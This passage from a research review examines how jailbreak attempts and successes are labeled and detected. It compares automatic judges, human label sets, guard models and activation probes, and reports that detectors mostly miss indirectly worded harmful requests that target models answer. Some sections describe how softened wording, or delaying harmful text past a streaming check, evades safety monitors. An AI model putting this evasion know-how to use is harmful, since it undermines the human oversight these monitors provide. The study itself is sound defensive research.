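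Graders can also miss that steps are in an impossible order. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps of harmless how-to articles, sometimes into another workable order and sometimes into an impossible one. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the articles it had accepted in their original order when the new order was impossible. SEAV changed its verdict on 61.0%, and on 9.6% when the new order still worked.

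The strictest rule for labeling a jailbreak successful is sometimes the wrong one. If a model answers a request for help with a crime but gets the details wrong, it has still broken its policy, even though the attacker got nothing usable. Wu and colleagues describe their strict rule as an addition to checks for refusal and policy compliance.

### Two sets of human labels

Researchers test automatic judges against human labels. JailbreakQR, from the JADES paper, is one of two recent datasets that provide such labels. It contains 400 pairs of harmful questions and responses, covering five attacks on four target models. Three annotators labeled each pair as failed, partially successful or successful, and the majority label became the final one. Their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and can count a disagreement between "failed" and "successful"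 as worse than one between neighbouring labels.

JailbreakQR's final labels were 145 failed, 138 partially successful and 117 successful. If partial successes count as positives, 64% of the dataset is positive, and if they count as negatives, 29% is. A developer whose detector needs two labels still has to choose between these options, even when agreement on the three labels is high.

JailMeter-Eva is smaller and leaves out refusals. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-4o-mini with 11 methods, discarded responses containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", and labeled 330 of the rest. They counted a response as successful if it showed an understanding of the user's intent and gave a complete, clear and on-topic answer, and 73 responses met this standard. Three annotators independently labeled 100 of the responses, and their agreement was 0.86 on Fleiss' kappa, a version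 of kappa for more than two annotators.

Agreement is high for a set without easy refusals, perhaps because the rule has one fairly concrete requirement. But annotators can agree and still miss the same factual error. In JailbreakQR, annotators labeled 117 responses successful, but JADES rated 48 of them only partially successful. Chu and colleagues suggest that JADES penalized small errors and gaps that the annotators had let pass.

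### Six automatic judges

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six automatic judges on both datasets, counting partial successes as positives. The judges work in different ways:

- HarmBench uses a classifier fine-tuned to recognize specified harmful behaviors.
- JailbreakBench asks a language model for a single overall verdict.
- JailbreakRadar asks a language model to apply its three criteria.
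- StrongREJECT checks for refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the response is.
- JADES splits the question into at most five weighted sub-questions, scores the answer to each from 0 to 1, and adds up the weighted scores.
- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of a response before judging whether they answer the question.

Chu and colleagues illustrate the JADES method with a reply that lists flour and sugar as bomb ingredients. The reply scores 0 for materials, 0.25 for its vague assembly steps and 0 for detonation. Assembly has a weight of 0.45, so the total is about 0.11, below the 0.25 threshold that separates failure from partial success.

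Every judge except HarmBench's classifier needs a general-purpose language model. Mu used the same one throughout, a Qwen model modified to refuse less, so that the judges would differ mainly in method. JADES performed best on every measure on both datasets, followed by StrongREJECT and then HarmBench, which reached 88.3% accuracy and an F1 score of 88.5% on JailbreakQR. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did much worse on both datasets. The table gives results for three of the judges, and its last two columns are counts calculated from Mu's percentages.

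| Judge | F1 on JailbreakQR | F1 on JailMeter-Eva | Successes found in JailMeter-Eva (of 73) | Failures wrongly called successes (of 257) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.5% | 89.3% | 67 | 10 |
| StrongREJECT | 89.8% | 85.0% | 65 | 15 |
| JailbreakBench | 81.2% | 69.6% | 55 | 30 |

Each dataset comes from a team that was promoting its own judge, so JADES's lead on its rival's dataset is more persuasive than its lead on its own, JailbreakQR. Mu's JailbreakQR figures for JADES imply about 211 positives, but the original labels give 255 under the same rule. The reason is unknown, though the two papers may have used different versions of the labels. Small differences between judges on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

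The language model inside a judge can matter as much as the judging method. On the same 330 JailMeter-Eva responses, StrongREJECT had an F1 score of 37.5% when Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini, and 85.0% in Mu's test. When Huang and colleagues switched to GPT-5.1, a more capable model, StrongREJECT found no successful jailbreaks. They suggest that a more capable model applies an already strict rubric even more strictly. GPT-5.1 might also have refused to grade the responses. Chu and colleagues saw this problem when they ran JADES with GPT-4.1. It often refused to process the harmful text, so its verdicts agreed poorly with GPT-4o's.

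JailMeter's accuracy also depended on the set-up. Huang and colleagues report 97.27% on their dataset, but in Mu's test JailMeter scored below JADES's 95.2%. A published accuracy therefore applies to a judge running on a particular underlying model, and a developer who changes the model needs to test the judge again.

### Why refusals flatter a judge

Refusals are easy negatives. Even a judge that does little more than detect "I'm sorry" will label them correctly, so including them raises its accuracy. The remaining negatives are answers that look cooperative but fail because they are vague, incomplete or off the point. The label for these answers depends on which of the criteria above is used.

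JailbreakBench's judge mislabeled 48 of the 330 answers in JailMeter-Eva, giving it an accuracy of 85.5% and a false positive rate of 11.7%. If the test set also included 330 plain refusals and the judge labeled them all correctly, its accuracy would rise to 92.7% and its false positive rate would fall to 5.1%, although it would be no better at judging difficult answers. Its precision would stay at 64.7%, because correctly labeled refusals add neither true nor false positives.

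Accuracy can mislead even without refusals. Huang and colleagues tested a judge that combined refusal phrases with Llama Guard, a guard model that checks responses against a safety policy. The judge missed all 73 successful jailbreaks in JailMeter-Eva, yet its accuracy was 77.88% because it correctly labeled the other 257 responses as failures.

### What judge errors do to a detector

Model judges assigned the labels in JailbreakBench's archive and the response labels in Aegis 2.0. A detector trained on such labels learns to predict the judge's verdict, including its mistakes. These mistakes do more damage when successful jailbreaks are rare, because a small error rate on a large number of failed attempts can produce more false successes than there are real ones.

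Let *s* be the share of exchanges that are real successes, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The share of labeled successes that are real, which is the judge's precision, is

*rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

On JailMeter-Eva, JADES labeled 67 of 73 real successes as successful (*r* = 91.8%), along with 10 of 257 failures (*f* = 3.9%). At these rates, if half of 10,000 exchanges were successes, it would label 4,589 successes and 195 failures as successful, so 96% of its positive labels would be correct. If only 360 were successes, about the same share as in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, it would label 330 successes and 375 failures as successful at the same rates, so only 47% of its positive labels would be correct.

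The second figure is too pessimistic for ordinary data because *f* comes from a dataset without refusals. If 90% of the failures were plain refusals that the judge always recognized, only 964 failures would be difficult to judge, and the judge would mislabel about 38 of those as successes. The table compares JADES with JailbreakBench's judge in all three situations.

| 10,000 exchanges | Correct positive labels, JADES | Correct positive labels, JailbreakBench |
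|---|---|---|
| 5,000 successes, no plain refusals | 96% | 87% |
| 360 successes, no plain refusals | 47% | 19% |
| 360 successes, 90% of failures are plain refusals | 90% | 71% |

How accurate a judge must be depends on how many failures are hard to tell from successes, relative to the number of real successes. An imperfect judge can be good enough for clumsy attacks that draw clear refusals, but labeling sophisticated attacks that draw long but useless answers requires a much better one.

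The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. For an exchange *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the probability that it is a real success. If the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of exchange, the probability that it labels *x* a success is

*f* + (*r* − *f*)*s*(*x*).

The probability that an exchange *x* receives a label rises with *s*(*x*), the probability that the label truly applies, as long as the labeling's true positive rate *r* is greater than its false positive rate *f*. With enough data, a detector trained on such labels could still rank exchanges in the right order, but its scores would be compressed into the range from *f* to *r* and its threshold would need adjusting.

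Real judges don't make errors so evenly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes earlier findings that model judges favour stylistic features such as completeness and formatting over factual correctness, and that they fail systematically when the data change. The counts in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* show that, on Llama-2, the search for refusal phrases wrongly labelled at least 87% of failed CodeChameleon attacks as successful, but at most 35% of failed DeepInception attacks. CodeChameleon hides requests in code, and DeepInception hides them in nested stories. A detector trained on those labels would learn that code-like attacks usually succeed, although the students judged that only 9.5% of them did, and more data of the same kind would make it more confident in this error.

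The same errors distort testing. Suppose JADES supplied the test labels for the set without plain refusals, and a perfect detector flagged exactly the 360 real successes in that set. The detector would match 330 of JADES's 705 positive labels, so its measured recall would be 47%. A detector that had learned JADES's mistakes could score higher.

Exchanges labeled as successes are rare enough that people could reread all 705 of them (7% of the 10,000) and remove most of the 375 false ones. The 30 successes that the judge missed would be harder to find, because they are spread among 9,295 exchanges labeled as failures.

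## How often do the two labels disagree?

The attempt label and the success label disagree only on failed attempts. If *a* is the share of a dataset's exchanges that are attempts, and *q* is the share of those attempts that succeed, the labels disagree on *a*(1 − *q*) of the exchanges.

In a dataset that contains only attacks, *a* is 1 and the labels disagree whenever an attack fails. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported tests of overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, and US reference models to 8%. If each response counts as a success, the labels would disagree on 6% of the DeepSeek exchanges and 92% of the US models' exchanges. In the Sapienza exercise, where 13.6% of attacks succeeded, they would disagree on 86.4%.

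Harmless conversations lower the overall rate of disagreement because both labels are negative for them. Researchers need a corpus that records the prompt's label, the model's name and the response's label for each conversation to measure disagreement in mixed data. Mishra and colleagues released such a corpus in October 2026.

### Seven models, 6,000 prompts

The prompts came from four public sources. AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful instructions, supplied 520. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, supplied 1,224 ordinary requests, which the researchers treated as benign. The rest came from deepset's injection dataset and a larger one, xTRam1, both of which mix injections with legitimate text. In total, 3,178 prompts (53%) were labeled malicious.

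Seven open-weight models (two Qwen, two Llama and three Gemma), with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each answered every prompt once. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checked whether each response complied with a malicious intent. It gave no clear label for 56 exchanges, which the researchers dropped. It marked 1,535 of the remaining 41,944 (3.66%) as harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.06.

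Two people labeled 1,050 exchanges, 150 from each model, to check the judge. The judge matched the first person on 95.4% of them (a kappa of 0.83) and the second on 92.6% (0.67). The two people matched each other on 92.6% (0.66), so the judge agreed with each of them at least as well as they agreed with each other. However, the second person marked only 103 exchanges as harmful, while the first marked 161 and the judge marked 163.

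The judge marked 15.5% of the audited exchanges as harmful, more than four times its rate in the full corpus, so they were almost certainly not a simple random sample. This makes the judge's error rate on the full corpus uncertain, but the reported totals allow a rough estimate. They imply that the first person confirmed 138 of the judge's 163 harmful labels and found 23 harmful responses among the 887 it labeled safe. The second person confirmed 94 and found 9. If the same proportions held throughout the corpus, 5.6% of responses would be harmful by the first person's standard and 3.1% by the second's.

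### Why agreement could not exceed 51%

The agreement of 50.46% and the kappa of 0.06 are low mainly because malicious labels are much more common than harmful responses. They are therefore weak evidence that the prompt label is almost useless as a guide to the response.

Suppose someone assigned both labels at random, keeping their overall frequencies. The labels would both be positive with probability 0.530 × 0.0366 and both negative with probability 0.470 × 0.9634. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

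*P*ₑ = 0.530 × 0.0366 + 0.470 × 0.9634 ≈ 0.472,

and kappa is

κ = (0.5046 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472) ≈ 0.06.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show how much kappa can fall when one label is far more common than the other. Two examiners who decided whether dogs were fit for breeding agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When the researchers altered the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. As one aid to interpretation, they describe the maximum kappa, the highest value possible given how often each rater used each label.

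Mishra and colleagues do not calculate the maximum possible agreement between the two labels, but their totals are enough to do so. Agreement would be highest if every harmful response came from a malicious-labeled prompt. The labels would then agree on those responses (3.66% of exchanges) and on every exchange with a benign-labeled prompt (47.0%), for a total of 50.7%. They would still disagree on the other 49.3%, because malicious-labeled prompts far outnumber harmful responses. The maximum kappa is about 0.07.

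The observed agreement is about 0.2 percentage points below that limit, which implies that about 50 harmful responses were to benign-labeled prompts. The exact number could be from about 35 to 65, depending on which 56 exchanges the researchers dropped. The other harmful responses, nearly 1,500, were to malicious-labeled prompts. The labels disagree on about 20,780 exchanges, and in more than 99% of these a malicious-labeled prompt received a safe response.

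The prompt label is therefore more informative than its kappa suggests. About 6.7% of exchanges with malicious-labeled prompts had harmful responses, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% of those with benign-labeled prompts. If used to detect harmful responses, the prompt label would have about 97% recall but only about 7% precision.

The same calculation is possible for the 1,250 exchanges that Hu and colleagues graded by hand. The commercial models gpt-4 and gpt-5.1 generated the responses, with content filtering switched off.

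| | Seven open-weight models | gpt-4 and gpt-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a positive label | 53% | 68% |
| Harmful responses | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| Agreement between the labels | 50.5% | 37.8% |
| Highest possible agreement | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| Kappa | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Positive prompts that drew a harmful response | 7% | 13% |
| Harmful responses that came from positive prompts | 97% | 77% |

In both datasets, most positive prompts received a safe response, so the pattern is not limited to small open-weight models. The datasets differ in the last row partly because their labeling rules differ. Hu and colleagues' annotators counted unrequested harmful content, while Gemini's labels were based on compliance with a malicious intent, which is hardly possible when the prompt is innocent.

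### Malicious prompts that may ask for nothing harmful

The main weakness of the 50.46% figure is the prompt label. Of the 3,178 prompts labeled malicious, 2,658 (84%) got that label because deepset or xTRam1 classed them as injections. If a model follows a harmless instruction in an injection, the corpus records a malicious prompt with a safe response. That exchange looks like a failed jailbreak, although the user never asked for disallowed content.

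Only the AdvBench prompts, which account for about 3,640 exchanges, are clearly attempts to obtain harmful output. The corpus contains 1,535 harmful responses, so even if all of them came from these prompts, at least 57% of the attempts failed. How often the labels disagree across the whole corpus depends on what the injections asked for. Mishra and colleagues include each prompt's source in their released data, so other researchers could calculate agreement separately for AdvBench.

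### The same prompt on different models

The models in the corpus responded harmfully at rates ranging from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Size did not predict the rate. The larger model had the lower rate in the Qwen and Llama families, but the largest Gemma model had the highest rate in the corpus.

The models also failed on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts that broke at least one model, only 18 broke all seven. Models in the same family shared some failures. For example, 43 prompts broke all three Gemma models but no others.

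These counts show the limits of a detector that reads only the prompt. If it flagged exactly the 509 prompts that jailbroke at least one model, whichever model was answering, it would catch every harmful response, but its precision would be only 43%. If it ignored the 159 prompts that jailbroke only one model, its precision would rise to 56% and its recall would fall to 90%, giving an F1 score of 0.69. To do much better, it would need to know which model was answering or see the response.

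Some of the difference between models could be luck, since each gave only one response per prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each request in a set without changing the wording. The attack success rate reached 50% under a model judge that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. They recommend reporting cumulative failures over repeated tries instead of the result of a single response.

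Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, reduced this problem by sampling 20 responses per prompt. They started with 1-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on 25 different collections of text, using three random seeds for each collection. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and the WildGuard classifier identified refusals. For every pair of models, the researchers correlated the two models' non-refusal rates across prompts and corrected for sampling noise.

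| What the two models share | Average correlation | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same original model, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same training text, but separate original training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the text nor the training run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Most of the drop in correlation appears when a developer retrains a model from scratch, even on identical text, so the old success labels may no longer apply. Repeating the safety training on the same original model changes the labels much less, at least when only the order of the examples differs.

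However, a correlation of 0.779 between unrelated models is still high. Much of what makes a jailbreak prompt effective is common to all of these models, which can be easy to miss when only 18 prompts out of 509 are reported. Yes-or-no labels also exaggerate the differences, because a small change in how often a model refuses a prompt can move that prompt across the cut-off. Chang and colleagues counted a prompt as reliably breaking a model if the model failed to refuse it at least 90% of the time. Even for two models with a correlation of 0.984, a quarter of the prompts that reliably broke one did not reliably break the other.

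These results measure refusal, so they count responses that complied without giving harmful help as non-refusals. WildGuard also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but an audit lowered that to 27.8%. When two of the researchers labeled responses from four of the models by hand, models that shared a training run still resembled each other more than models that shared only the text. This has not yet been shown for much larger models.

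The topic of a request also affects how often the labels disagree. In Hu and colleagues' hand-graded data, 24.9% of prompts with harmful sexual content drew a response that was harmful in the same way, compared with 7.3% for hate, 8.3% for violence and 11.3% for self-harm. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that, within the single topic of cybersecurity, this Chinese open-weight model refused most of a set of openly malicious cyberattack requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. The exploit tasks had no openly malicious framing, so an annotator might not label them as attempts.

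### Predicting harm with and without the response

Mishra and colleagues also tested how well five classifiers could predict the response label. Prompt-Guard-2 and ProtectAI's version of DeBERTa-v3 are small classifiers built to flag suspicious prompts. The guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard can also read responses. LAYA is a general decision model. The researchers fine-tuned each one on exchanges from the corpus, then tested it on 6,998 others, first with the response and then without it.

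| Classifier | AUPRC before fine-tuning, with response | AUPRC after fine-tuning, prompt only | AUPRC after fine-tuning, with response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

A random ranking would score about 0.036. Every classifier did better when given the response, and Llama Guard improved the most. At its chosen threshold, Llama Guard had a recall of 87.6% and a precision of 74.9%, so it caught about 218 of the roughly 249 harmful responses in the test set and raised about 73 false alarms.

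Without the response, Llama Guard scored 0.052, while the other four classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on the same prompts. Llama Guard's low score therefore does not show that prompts contain almost no useful information. All five classifiers had learned from prompts and responses together, and Llama Guard may have come to rely on the response. The researchers did not train any classifier on prompts alone, so the best score achievable without the response is unknown. It is probably at least 0.51, since LAYA reached that without such training.

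For those four classifiers, adding the response mainly reduced false alarms. With thresholds chosen for prompts alone, their precision was between 46% and 49%, so more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe. Adding the response raised precision to between 58% and 64%. Their F1 scores rose from about 0.54 to between 0.65 and 0.70, roughly what the imaginary detector with perfect knowledge of the prompts could achieve. Only Llama Guard, at 0.81, scored clearly higher.

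Gemini labeled both the training set and the test set, so the scores measure how well a classifier predicts Gemini's labels. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from learning Gemini's particular standard.

### How much of the response is enough

A detector that needs the full response can keep it from the user only if the operator withholds the text until it is complete. Mishra and colleagues therefore tested the fine-tuned classifiers on only the beginning of each response, lengthening it in steps of 10%. With the first 30%, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from about 0.05 with no response to about 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 with the full text. The other four classifiers made most of their gains by 10%.

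None of the classifiers had been trained on incomplete responses, so detectors trained on them might do better. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor trained for this task that detected about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks a response sentence by sentence, detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

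Early detection can be misleading if the detector is reacting to the prompt rather than the response. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Two earlier detectors, including the monitor from *From Judgment to Interference*, tended to intervene before that point. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) suggests one reason. In the paper's first training corpus, 97.8% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so a detector could score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. A detector trained on this corpus handled only 13.9% of pairs correctly when tested on paired safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt.

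This shortcut cannot fully explain Mishra and colleagues' result, because their classifiers already had the prompt and still improved when they saw the start of the response. But the classifiers may rely on openings such as "Sure!" or "I can't help", and a model can still refuse after the first or comply after the second. Mishra and colleagues note that an attacker who knew about the monitor could ask for a harmless introduction or delay the harmful part until after a check.

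The study also did not run a monitor on live responses. The length of a live response is unknown until it ends, so a monitor cannot be set to check it at the 30% mark. It would have to check after fixed numbers of tokens, and the study did not measure how much harmful text a user would see before the monitor stopped the model.

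## What does a detector learn from labels of attempts, and does it catch the attacks that work?

A detector trained on attempt labels can learn to use any feature of a prompt that tends to accompany bad intent. That could be the meaning of the request, blunt wording, a familiar jailbreak template or a habit of the people who wrote the dataset. A detector that relies on cues other than meaning can score well and still miss many of the attacks that work, because the wording that makes a request easy to detect may also make the target model refuse it. Good evidence supports this for harmful requests, but a study of prompt injections found no sign of it.

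### What the training loss rewards

Developers usually train a detector to minimize cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the detector gives less probability to the correct label. If *d*(*p*) is the detector's probability that prompt *p* is an attempt, the loss on an actual attempt is −ln *d*(*p*). Failed and successful attempts have the same label, so with *q* again for the share that succeed, the average loss over all attempts is

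(1 − *q*) × (average loss on failed attempts) + *q* × (average loss on successful attempts).

In the Sapienza exercise, 13.6% of attempts succeeded (*q*). If a detector started by giving every prompt a 0.5 probability of being an attempt, failed attempts would account for 86.4% of its loss on attempts, and the fastest way to improve would be to learn what failed attempts have in common. A detector that caught every failed attempt and no successful ones would have a recall of 86.4%.

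Later in training, once the detector gives failed attempts a probability of 0.99 and successful ones 0.3, about 95% of the remaining loss on attempts comes from the successful ones. That should push the detector to improve on them, but it has few to learn from, and raising their scores may also raise the scores of harmless prompts with similar wording. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, suggests that models learn simple cues first, such as the word "exploit", and that once those cues have removed most of the loss, little remains to teach the model about harmful intent.

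Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the problem in terms of mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If *z* is the label and φ(*x*) is a surface feature of prompt *x*, they expect a detector to learn a shortcut when

*I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*).

When attempt labels are accurate, no surface feature can predict them better than the user's intent, because intent determines the label. But a detector could still rely on a surface feature that predicts the label almost as well and is much easier to learn.

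Li and colleagues' experiments fit the weaker condition. They tested language models fine-tuned to reject prompt injections, putting two harmless exam questions in each prompt. On one set of questions, a defended version of Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The undefended model refused the second only 4% of the time. Injections in the training data often come late in a prompt, so the defended model had apparently learned to associate late positions with attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that defenses of this type missed 73–86% of attacks without the usual cues and rejected 25–71% of benign content.

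### Keywords and sentence forms

Guard models learn similar shortcuts for harmful requests. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for them in WildGuard's training data, where safe prompts are typically questions and harmful ones are typically instructions. They scored each word *w* by how strongly it goes with a label *y*:

LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) × log( *p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*) ).

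A word scores high for a label when it is common and makes that label much more likely. The five highest-scoring items for the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". When the researchers gave WildGuard random lists of words that scored high for the harmful label, it generally flagged more of them as the lists grew longer, although the lists contained no request.

Such cues also help the detector. Tasawong and colleagues estimated their effect by shuffling the words in each prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and scoring the shuffled prompt. When they subtracted the estimated effect of the harmful-label words from WildGuard's scores, its average precision on six benchmarks rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but its recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%.

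Detectors that read a language model's activations have the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers of this kind, called probes, to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but a simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well. The researchers then replaced the harmful content and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labeled most of these harmless versions as harmful, and their accuracy fell to 8–37%. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 83–100%.

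*The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on a test without telltale vocabulary, which means the probes ranked most harmful prompts below most harmless ones. Probes may also rely on cues that identify the dataset rather than the attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined probes trained on 18 datasets and classed 28–44% of their most important features as dataset-specific shortcuts.

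These experiments do not compare attempt labels with success labels on the same prompts, so they cannot show that attempt labels produce more shortcuts than other labels would. They also do not show whether a target model would answer the missed prompts.

### Recall on the requests that a model answers

Karne (2026) tested this directly in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. The study uses 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Each has an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, which ask for the same thing but differ in how openly they state the aim. One of the three is the original wording. Of the originals, 335 were blunt, 298 direct and 14 indirect, so these widely used test sets contain very few indirect requests.

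Two annotators read 100 of the sets and judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of them. They identified the indirect version in 88% and 83% of the sets but often confused the direct and blunt versions with each other. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt wording.

The target model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, responded to each version eight times. Karne counted a request as answered if a judge model found harmful help in at least one of the eight responses. Gemma answered 60 of the requests (9.3%) in their original wording, 12 in the blunt version, 71 in the direct version and 340 in the indirect version. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both found at least one answer harmful when they compared it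 with the original request, so in most cases Gemma was not just answering a milder question.

Karne set the threshold of each of seven detectors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Four of the detectors were guard models that read only the prompt, including gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy. Two were probes trained on Gemma's activations on 3,000 labeled prompts from WildGuardMix. The linear probe reads the activations at one position in the prompt, and the attention probe combines the activations at all positions. The seventh, Latent Guard, checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones.

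The table gives the results for indirect wording. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. The last column counts how many of these reached Gemma unflagged.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
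| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every detector caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. The gap was widest for Llama Guard 3, whose recall was 6.4 times as high on refused requests, and narrowest for gpt-oss-safeguard, at 1.1 times. But on direct wording, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 78% of refused requests and only 39% of answered ones. Its scores were unstable, so Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

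A high AUROC can hide poor detection of the requests that Gemma would answer. The attention probe has 0.92 in the AUROC column, but at the 1% threshold it caught only 22% of those requests. AUROC covers refused and answered requests together, and it includes thresholds that would flag far too many harmless messages.

Karne split the requests into eight harm categories, and in every category the four guard models' combined recall was higher on the requests Gemma refused. Severity could still explain the difference, because requests within a category vary and Gemma may answer the milder ones while the detectors flag the more serious ones. The 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly are better evidence, because the request stays the same and only the wording changes.

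Looser thresholds helped some detectors more than others. At a 10% false positive rate, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344 requests, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. WildGuard's recall at that rate was nearly equal on refused and answered requests. Combining detectors helped little. When Karne held each pair to a shared 1% false positive rate and flagged a request if either detector did, no pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. When the two detectors' scores were averaged instead, only one of the 21 pairs beat it.

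The pattern was weaker with a second target model, Qwen3-32B. It answered 482 of the indirect requests, and the guard models' recall was 1.0 to 3.4 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. The best guard still missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen refused in blunt form and answered in softer form. In a different setting, 57% of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed had drawn a harmful response.

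A detector can look more effective than it is when its target model refuses many of the same prompts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted each one's refusals separately in a system with WildGuard in front of the target model. In the tests where WildGuard received disguised attacks in the form they were sent, it produced only 41–45% of the system's refusals, and the target model produced the rest.

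### Bluntness as a shared cue

Karne's explanation is that the detectors and the target model both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measures how far each prompt's activations lie along a "harm direction", which runs from the average activations for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. Distances are given in standard deviations (SDs), calculated from harmless WildChat prompts.

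With indirect wording, the requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 SD and those it answered averaged 1.2 SD. The 344 requests that it answered only when they were worded more softly scored an average of 3.8 SD lower in the version it answered than in the blunt one. Latent Guard applies a threshold of 2.1 SD to almost exactly this measure, so it tends to miss the requests that Gemma answers. Softening the same 344 requests also lowered their scores inside Qwen3Guard, a separate model, by 2.1 SD.

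The correlation could have other causes, so Karne also intervened on Qwen3Guard. The study calculated the average difference in activations between the blunt and indirect versions of half the requests, then added it to the guard's activations for the indirect versions of the other half, leaving the text unchanged. Among requests that Gemma answers, the guard flagged 26% without the intervention, 57% with a fifth of the difference added, and 100% with all of it. With random changes of the same size, it flagged 26–28%.

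The effect persisted when the difference came from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests. Adding all of that difference raised the share flagged to 96%. It also raised the harm measure by 3.8 SD, which suggests that the apparent harm direction is partly a direction for bluntness. However, the experiment covers only one guard and changed eight layers at once, so it doesn't show exactly how the guard produces its verdict.

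Bluntness is a reasonable cue for a detector that reads only the prompt, because many indirect questions are innocent and a detector with a 1% limit on false positives cannot flag them all. But the target model's refusals depend on the same cue, so the detector tends to miss the indirect harmful requests that the model is also more likely to answer.

### The same labels with more varied wording

Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, of which Gemma answers 105 when they are worded indirectly. The training used attempt labels, so a harmful request was labeled positive in every wording, whether or not Gemma would answer it. The experiment therefore tests whether better examples can help without changing how requests are labeled.

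In the table, each version of the guard has a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. False positives are measured on two harder sets of harmless requests, one with indirect wording and one with harmful-sounding words, such as the question about killing a Python process. The last column is average recall on 24 sets of harmful prompts from other benchmarks.

| Added training data | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, harmful-sounding word | Recall on other benchmarks |
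|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
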